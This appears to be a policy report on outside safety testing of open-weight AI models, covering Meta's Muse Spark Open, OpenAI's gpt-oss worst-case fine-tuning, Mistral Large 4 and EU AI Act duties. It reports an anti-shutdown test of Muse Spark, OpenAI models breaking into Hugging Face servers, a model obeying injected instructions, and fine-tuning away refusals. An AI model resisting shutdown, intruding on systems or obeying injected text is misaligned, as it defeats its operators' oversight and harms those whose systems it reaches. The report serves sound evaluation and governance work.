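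PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the new model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which Meta had already introduced as a closed model. Version 1.2 came after version 1.1, so it was hosted-only for at most 14 weeks. Anyone who tested the hosted model in that time tested a slightly different model, because Meta gave the open version extra safety training.

The announcement says little about how Meta tested the result:

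| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Closed, April 2026 | Closed, July 2026 | Open-weight, October 2026 |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Likely high | High | Not stated in the announcement |
| Hacking risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Not stated in the announcement |
| Meta's conclusion | Moderate or lower risk with safeguards | Moderate or lower risk with safeguards | Met the framework's thresholds for release |
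| Outside testers | Apollo Research, Irregular and others | Irregular, Gray Swan | None named in the announcement |

Meta wrote that the extra training had produced "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also said that the model met the release thresholds in what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement does not specify those thresholds or mention worst-case fine-tuning. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

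So people could download the weights before they could read the full evaluation. Meta had also published its first Muse Spark report after launch, but that model was closed, so Meta could still have corrected a serious mistake. Other people already have copies of Muse Spark Open. The company Unsloth, for example, converted the model for use on personal machines and put its version online as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

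### Do the closed-model tests apply to the open version?

Meta tested three forms of Muse Spark 1.1: the complete service, with all its filters and monitoring; the released model, with its refusal training but without the surrounding filters; and a helpful-only version. Their results apply to Muse Spark Open to very different degrees.

Test results for the complete hosted service apply least to downloaded copies of the model. Meta relied partly on systems that deter persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time, and it had adapted these safeguards to its API. Someone who asks the hosted model many small questions about making a pathogen might attract attention after a week, even if each question looks innocent. Meta can't see questions put to a downloaded copy, so it wouldn't detect this pattern there even if the person continued for a year.

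Tests of the released model alone are more useful for predicting what happens to honest users. For example, Meta tested how often Muse Spark 1.1 obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. On one such test, AgentDojo, it obeyed them in 0.7 percent of attempts with no outside defences, down from 11.9 percent for the first Muse Spark. A company that downloads Muse Spark Open to sort its email has no reason to remove the model's safety training, so this result probably still applies, unless the later training changed it.

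The helpful-only version is the best guide to what malicious users could do with the model. Meta treated that version's scores as an upper bound on what the released model could do. That makes sense for a closed model, but for an open-weight model the scores are closer to a lower bound, because an attacker can also fine-tune it. PyTorch released its training tools for Muse Spark Open on the same day as the weights. They support both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. Honest developers need these tools to adapt the model. Meta could have used similar methods before release to estimate the worst case.

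Test results can also go out of date quickly, because a model's risks can rise or fall between versions. Within three months of its first release, Muse Spark had become much better at hacking exercises. Its score on a test of whether it would act against its operators, for instance to avoid being shut down, had fallen from 47.7 to 1.1, where lower is better. Apollo's findings cover the first version of Muse Spark and Irregular's cover the first two, but Muse Spark Open is based on the next version, with further training.

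These differences make it hard to understand how Muse Spark Open met Meta's thresholds. Meta had rated version 1.1 high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before it applied safeguards, and it cannot enforce some of those safeguards once other people run the weights on their own computers. A successor is unlikely to contain less knowledge unless its developer deliberately removes some.

Meta may have considered the additional safety training a sufficient safeguard, in which case its conclusion applies only to unmodified copies. It may instead have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, which would last longer, or decided that the release added little to what people could already download. Meta didn't explain in the announcement which of these reasons, if any, it relied on.

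There is some evidence for the last possibility. In April, Meta compared the first Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the hardest steps in making and using such weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, compared with 53.3 for the best of the others. On biological threats it scored 50.0 against 56.3, and on carrying out an operation the two tied at 92.0. By these measures, publishing that model would have given attackers only modest new help, mainly with chemical weapons. But the comparison is from April, Meta chose the other models, and Muse Spark Open comes from a later version.

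Meta could answer much of this by publishing test results for Muse Spark Open after a determined effort to fine-tune it for harm, alongside scores for the best existing open-weight models. It could also let an outside team check the work. Neither step would have required a government agreement.

### Meta's reasons and its critics

Meta's main argument for open weights, made in its October announcement, is that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. Meta also said there that publishing weights helps safety research across the field. The research argument has some force, because other researchers could now further investigate results like Apollo's finding on evaluation awareness, although in a later version of the model.

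Many developers had built products on Llama, and Meta's decision to keep the first Muse Spark closed worried them, according to *Life After Llama*. They had no assurance that Meta would keep offering a model they could run and adapt themselves.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang also expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants the United States to remain at the centre of it. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards this as a good thing, because they would be adopting its core principles. This is plausible as a commercial strategy but weaker as a safety argument, because developers can also train those principles out of the model.

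Meta has kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, closed and has released no performance data on it. Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta therefore accepts one part of its critics' case, that some models are too risky to publish, at least for a while. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg had recently suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

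Meta has been selective about oversight. It joined the White House accord and said it hoped to sign with CAISI, but it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. It has also published unflattering results, such as Apollo's. Meta seems comfortable with outside testing when it can choose the testers and the terms, as do most of its competitors.

Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) thinks this is not enough. In a letter to Zuckerberg two days after Meta disclosed the hacking incident, she called for federal standards for testing, rules on containing models during tests, and a duty to disclose what goes wrong. She also asked who at Meta could approve running a model with weaker refusals, whether Meta had told any federal agency about the incident, and whether staff had been watching the test as it happened.

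The letter is about containment and does not discuss open weights, but it raises a difficulty for early access. Evaluators of open-weight models need to test them without their refusals, which makes an accident more likely if the test environment is badly sealed. Federal rules on isolation could reduce that danger. Rules that discouraged such testing would increase it, because the first people to try an open-weight model without its refusals would then be members of the public, working outside any test environment.

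## OpenAI's gpt-oss: outside review before the weights were published

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, its staff tested the larger one by training it to be as dangerous as they could make it, and outside experts reviewed their method. Meta mentioned no such test when it announced Muse Spark Open fourteen months later.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Altman had also announced a delay in June, according to Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. *Open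 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads at over 3 million a month.

### Testing the model an attacker could make

In OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object to refusal tests, much as the Center for AI Policy did over Llama 3.1, because these tests measure only the version the developer releases. On written questions about planning a biological attack, for example, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and improved the model's performance in biology, the modified version beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

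Worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, is meant to measure that second score before an attacker does. The result depends heavily on what skills and resources the testers assume the attacker has. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It trained one version of gpt-oss further in biology and another in hacking, and gave both a web browser.

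OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The company left self-improvement out of this exercise because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little extra training. In biology, a model reaches the policy's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

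The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. It also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the tuned model could do

The table combines results from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

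| Test of the tuned model | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological attacks | Worse | About the same | Better |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge in biology | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus (80 percent) |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the 54 percent baseline |
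| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below the 36.4 percent baseline |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | No baseline given |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 points worse | Not compared | No baseline |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared | No baseline |

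o3 scores slightly higher on practical knowledge in the model card. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card's are for the released version. A one-point gap in either direction is too small to matter much.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability. The best evidence for this is the test on unpublished lab procedures, where gpt-oss beat all three open-weight rivals by more than chance would explain, even before the extra training. Scientists wrote the test from their own work, so the models could not have found the answers online.

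The training barely improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75 percent of them. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but they would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network.

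Wallace said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OpenAI warned in the model card that its hacking scores were probably lower bounds. This is the safer reading because the team had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools. It also did not try putting back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data, which a patient attacker might attempt.

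OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, apparently to little effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. This is disappointing given UK AISI's finding that filtering training data can make a model much harder to misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works may depend on how a developer does it, but model cards often omit the details needed to compare methods.

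### What the reviewers received

OpenAI chose METR, SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks) and the researcher Daniel Kang as outside reviewers. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and the researchers who wrote the paper answered questions for an hour.

METR (2025) also received transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. Its list of what OpenAI initially shared does not include gpt-oss, either as weights or through an interface. METR therefore judged the method from its results on o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' advice. METR could help improve the tests but could not check for itself what the fine-tuned gpt-oss could do.

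SecureBio evaluated the tuned gpt-oss with standard benchmarks, biological design tasks and manual attempts to get harmful help. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable than o3. The model card does not specify whether SecureBio had the weights or used an interface.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the review as a "multi-week process" but gives no exact length. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned measuring catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the new weights.

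OpenAI said it had asked for a review of its methods because few organisations outside the major AI companies could do fine-tuning on this scale. That is a fair reason for OpenAI to do the training itself, but it doesn't explain why METR couldn't test the resulting model, as SecureBio did. OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5, a closed model it released the same month, and some tested it with fewer safeguards. So at least some evaluators got better access to GPT-5 than METR got to gpt-oss, even though GPT-5 was the only one of the two that OpenAI could still correct after release.

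There is no public sign that CAISI or UK AISI took part in the review. The model card names neither, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published five weeks after the release, describes their work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 without mentioning gpt-oss. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, and that summer UK AISI was testing versions of OpenAI's closed systems with some safeguards removed.

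### Which advice OpenAI took

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It gave the model more practice at finding mistakes in lab procedures, added the test based on unpublished procedures, updated an old virology test, and reported refusals separately from real failures.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

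- One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from the rest.
- Another was to stop using ProtocolQA, the test on published lab procedures, when deciding whether a model was High. OpenAI agreed that it was imperfect but thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- The last was to measure how far open-weight models could fill in where closed ones refuse. OpenAI's closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of the tests, so it thought the comparison would reveal little.

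METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the table in METR's account adds up to eight. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent points.

The sixth was about what would count as High. The o3 model had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR thought ProtocolQA might therefore be especially important to the rating, and asked OpenAI to explain its criteria. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set before it saw the results, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much higher the published scores would have had to be to stop the release.

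All the changes OpenAI listed were to its tests and reporting. METR also made one low-priority suggestion about safeguards, which OpenAI did not adopt. The review probably improved the evidence about gpt-oss, but there is no public sign that it made the model safer.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, saying that drafts are confidential. METR disclosed the request and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. It published the account on October 23, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the results.

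### Is it acceptable to add only a little?

OpenAI's evidence supported the release because it showed that gpt-oss stayed below the company's High capability threshold and added little to what people could already download. The second point is an argument from marginal risk. If Kimi K2 already helps attackers as much as gpt-oss would, withholding gpt-oss protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of a useful model.

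When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available, and the tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Gpt-oss was as capable as before, but its marginal risk had fallen within weeks because two other companies had published their models' weights.

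Critics worry that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each developer can truthfully call its own increase small, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues accept this objection, which also appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and urge developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase.

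Critics can also object that comparing a model with ones that nobody outside the developer tested before release lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. Zhang points out that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

OpenAI's comparison had errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rival models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But it compared only test scores, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models can also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b. A model that matches them while running on a single chip gives more people access to the same abilities.

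A defender of the marginal-risk argument can reply that the baseline is real, because attackers can download Kimi K2 whether or not anyone tested it early, and OpenAI's restraint would not change that. This is a good answer for a single release, but it does not address small increases in risk that add up over many releases. A fixed ceiling would address them, because developers would refuse to publish any model above a certain level of danger, however small the increase over earlier models.

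OpenAI's High level was such a ceiling, which makes its case for gpt-oss stronger than the marginal-risk argument alone. But a ceiling can reassure outsiders only if they know where it is set, and it does not bind developers who never adopted it. It also stops helping once a model passes it, as Muse Spark 1.1 passed Meta's ceiling for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied. Meta would therefore have no such ceiling to support a marginal-risk argument for publishing the next version.

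### Use of the method since gpt-oss

Later in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content by a user-supplied safety policy. They are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. The earlier worst-case tests are therefore still relevant, since an attacker could just as well start from the original gpt-oss.

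It is unclear how many other developers use worst-case fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues call a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. Smaller companies may struggle to afford such testing if they have to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing.

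Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. Worst-case fine-tuning can show a developer that a model has reached that level, but it can't make the model safe to publish. They thought safe publication would probably require new safeguards that prevent people from training a model for particular harmful tasks, along with better defences in wider society.

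## Mistral and the European Union's rules

Mistral AI, a Paris company that has published open-weight models since 2023, let outsiders attack its largest model for about three weeks before it released the weights in October 2026. Some of the outsiders worked for governments, though Mistral did not name any. Mistral did this voluntarily, but since August 2026 EU law has let a regulator demand access to powerful models, including those of American and Chinese developers.

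### Who tested Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on October 6 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" would red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities, attacking it to find its weaknesses.

The public could already use the preview, so this was special access rather than early access, given while the model was only hosted. The weights came out on October 29, 17 working days after the preview. Unless some testers started earlier, that is slightly short of the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice.

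The testers may also have had a weaker model than the one people can now download. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent. It is not publicly known whether the testers received newer versions during that training.

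Even the preview solved 93 percent of the hacking exercises in Cybench, about the same as Muse Spark 1.1, the model for which Meta could no longer rule out a high hacking risk. One public benchmark can't establish how dangerous a model is, and the two companies may have run it differently. But the score suggests that Large 4 warranted the kind of worst-case fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss, and there is no public record of anyone doing it before the release.

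Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests, the main safety figure in coverage of the release. That figure describes the model with its safety training intact. Mistral also advertises that Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it, while several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused. Defenders need models that will do this kind of work. Nolan recounts that after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face's team switched to a Chinese open model because closed ones refused much of the work. But attackers can also use a model's ability to reproduce software flaws.

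When Mistral published the weights, it thanked developers, early-access customers and partners for their feedback. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) says a detailed technical report was still to come. As with Muse Spark Open, people could download the model before they could read a full account of it. No public record shows which authorities took part, what they found or whether Mistral changed anything as a result.

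### Mistral's earlier record

Mistral joined the Bletchley testing statement in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it was one of 16 companies that promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The companies also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments, "as appropriate". In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found that Mistral had published only a scheme for moderating users' input, with no capability testing.

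Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025, rated the company on what it disclosed about Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral scored zero on disclosure of risk evaluations, risk thresholds and outside testing before release. A developer could earn the point for outside testing by stating that nobody had done any, so the zero shows only that Mistral didn't disclose whether any took place.

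Mistral released Large 3, its largest open-weight model of 2025, in the same month. It reported the model's rank on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers, but that rank measures popularity rather than safety. There appears to be no record of anyone outside Mistral testing Large 3 for safety before its release.

Nor does any agreement with UK AISI or with INESIA, the institute France set up in early 2025 to coordinate AI testing by its existing public bodies. Either could have been among the "state authorities" that tested Large 4. The British government would probably not confirm whether UK AISI was. When a member of parliament asked which other companies had given UK AISI access before release, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

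### Where the open-source exemption ends

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is usually its developer. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the licence must actually grant these freedoms. Large 3 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Large 4's licence restricts companies that sell access to the model as a hosted service, so it probably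 fails this condition even though anyone can download the weights.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk, specific to the most capable models, that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security, and could spread widely through the products built on those models. The Act's preamble explains that the transparency of an open-source model is not enough to excuse its developer from managing such risks.

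| Duty under the Act | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Other licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Required | Required | Required |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based outside it | Exempt | Required | Required |
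| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Not required | Required |

The law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

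6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches the figure Meta reported, which is almost four times the threshold.

For a model like Large 4, the compute estimate includes only the parameters used for each token, about 49 billion. The model would cross the threshold at roughly 34 trillion training tokens, not counting later reinforcement learning. Mistral does not appear to have published how many tokens it used, but it trained the model on 3,800 recent Nvidia chips. If each ran at a typical 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Large 4 is therefore probably over the threshold, but outsiders can't be sure.

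A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance is harder to ensure after release.

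### What the code asks for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, test it against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, though its preamble mentions testing by the developer or independent outsiders, "as appropriate".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each model with systemic risk. Developers must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

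A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a given risk in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the code. The new model must do no better on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else about it should be likely to raise the risk.
- The developer searched early, for instance with an open call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

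A developer would struggle to use its own hosted model as the reference for an open-weight version, because users can run the open-weight version without the developer's filters and monitoring. Under the code, developers should also make their safeguards robust enough for the way they plan to release a model, including against threats such as fine-tuning attacks. No known safeguard reliably withstands these attacks, so very capable open-weight models would be difficult to release if developers took this literally.

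The second exception is easier to use. Few organisations can fine-tune a trillion-parameter model the way a well-funded attacker would, so a developer might search in good faith and still not find one. The AI Office could check how hard the developer looked, but the public would usually not know.

After release, signatories must also give outside researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can do this by letting people download the weights, so the requirement gives researchers little extra access to an open-weight model.

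### When the report arrives

Signatories must send the AI Office a model report by the time they place the model on the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. The AI Office receives an unredacted version, of which at most a summary is made public. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one.

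The Act covers models available in the EU through an API as well as by download, so the October 6 preview of Large 4 probably counts as placing it on the market. If the model does pose systemic risk, a full report could then arrive as late as October 27, two days before the weights are released. If a developer published similar weights on October 29 with no preview, the full report could arrive around November 19, three weeks after the release could no longer be stopped or changed.

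The extra training before October 29 might have required an updated report. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for its safety must reassess the risks and finish the new report before releasing the change. Moving from a hosted service to published weights could undermine that case even without further training. Whether Mistral sent any such report is not public.

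In a model report, the developer tells the AI Office what it did and found. If it tested only a version that refused dangerous requests, even a thorough and honest report could miss what the weights can do. Officials would need access to the model to run tests of their own choosing and check the developer's results.

### The AI Office's own power to test

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its testing and safeguards.

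If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also order a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI has no comparable powers.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Days earlier, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is enough to examine a few models closely, but probably not every major release.

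The AI Office began by sending providers formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to demand access to any model, although it could have done so confidentially.

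After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Can the AI Office test a model before release?

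Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act is less clear on this, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. This suggests the AI Office could not demand a model that has never left its developer's computers.

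There are also arguments for a wider reading. Developers must notify the Commission before releasing a model if they know it will cross the compute threshold, and under the preamble they are expected to evaluate it before it first reaches the market. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and encourages developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training. These passages support early contact, but none of them plainly gives the AI Office a right to enter a company and test an unreleased model. No public case has settled the question so far.

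The law is clearer for a model like Large 4, which Mistral released in stages. Once European customers could use the preview, the AI Office could invoke Article 92 while Mistral still held the weights. But the office has to consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model, and it has to give the developer time to provide access. The office would have struggled to do all this and finish a serious evaluation in 23 days. When a developer publishes its weights on the first day, the office has no such period.

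An order to recall a model also has much less effect once the weights are published. In June, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that nobody could suspend access to a model once its developer had published the weights. Stock meant this as a reason to choose Mistral, and it is a good one for a bank or hospital. The same limit would apply to an EU order, which could cover only Mistral's own files and service.

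### Mistral signed the code, Meta did not

Mistral signed the code in July 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the part that covers outside evaluation.

Meta is still bound by the Act. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, publishing Muse Spark Open's weights does not exempt Meta if the model poses systemic risk, because the open-source exemption does not cover such models. Meta must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but it can choose another way of showing that it has done so, such as arguing that its own tests are good enough without an independent evaluator.

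The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Meta may therefore face more government testing than Mistral, but only if the AI Office makes those requests.

Mistral has formally accepted a stronger duty than Meta, but its public record is not obviously better. Meta published risk ratings for its closed Muse models and named some of the outside testers, while Mistral said only what kinds of organisation tested Large 4. Some of these could have qualified as independent evaluators under the code, but cybersecurity companies that are also partners or customers might not. Mistral may have explained this to the AI Office in a confidential report.

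### Chinese weights on European computers

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. Its preamble lists direct download as one way to do this. A Chinese company that commercially releases weights for Europeans to download therefore has the same duties as Mistral, in addition to anything Chinese law requires.

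These duties are light for open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold. Some strong models fall below it. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. Its developer would then need to appoint an EU representative and carry out the full risk evaluation.

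Making a developer comply is harder. The AI Office can write to the developer's representative, if there is one, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. A company that sells a hosted service to European customers has revenue at stake there, but one that only uploads free files may have no money or staff in Europe, and the Commission might struggle to collect the fine.

Some developers try to avoid the law by excluding Europe from their licences, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a European company then builds such a model into a product for the EU market, that company takes on the provider's duties. This gives the AI Office a company it can hold responsible, but a small software firm can't report on training it wasn't involved in.

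Once the weights are public, the AI Office can test the model without the developer's cooperation, and Article 92 adds only the chance to ask for things the developer did not publish. But the results of tests done after release come too late to affect it.

### Are the rules too heavy?

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete. Mistral signed the code a week later, so it evidently found the rules acceptable, or at least thought signing was better than not signing.

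The objection has some force for a company of Mistral's size. Stock told Nolan that Mistral had trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Evaluators, lawyers and a month's delay cost a small developer proportionally more than they cost Google. The compute threshold also applies to more companies as chips improve. If chips rent for four dollars an hour each, a month on 3,800 of them would cost about $11 million, which a start-up could comfortably afford.

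Defenders of the rules can reply that the Act already spares most open-source developers the heaviest duties. The Commission can raise the threshold as technology changes. The code also lets developers reuse earlier work when a new model is no more dangerous than the last, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. A company that can afford to train a model as good at hacking as Large 4 can probably afford outside testing.

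Nobody can recall published weights, so outside testing is easier to justify than the paperwork, especially when a full report can arrive three weeks after release. Requiring a less detailed report earlier, and giving the AI Office a fixed period to test the model before release, might burden developers less and give officials more time to act on what they find.

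## DeepSeek: US government evaluations after release

The US government's CAISI has published two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised the technology industry in January 2025. CAISI had no early access to the models and tested them after they were available for anyone to download.

| Model | Released | CAISI published its report | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
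| R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
| R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 125 |
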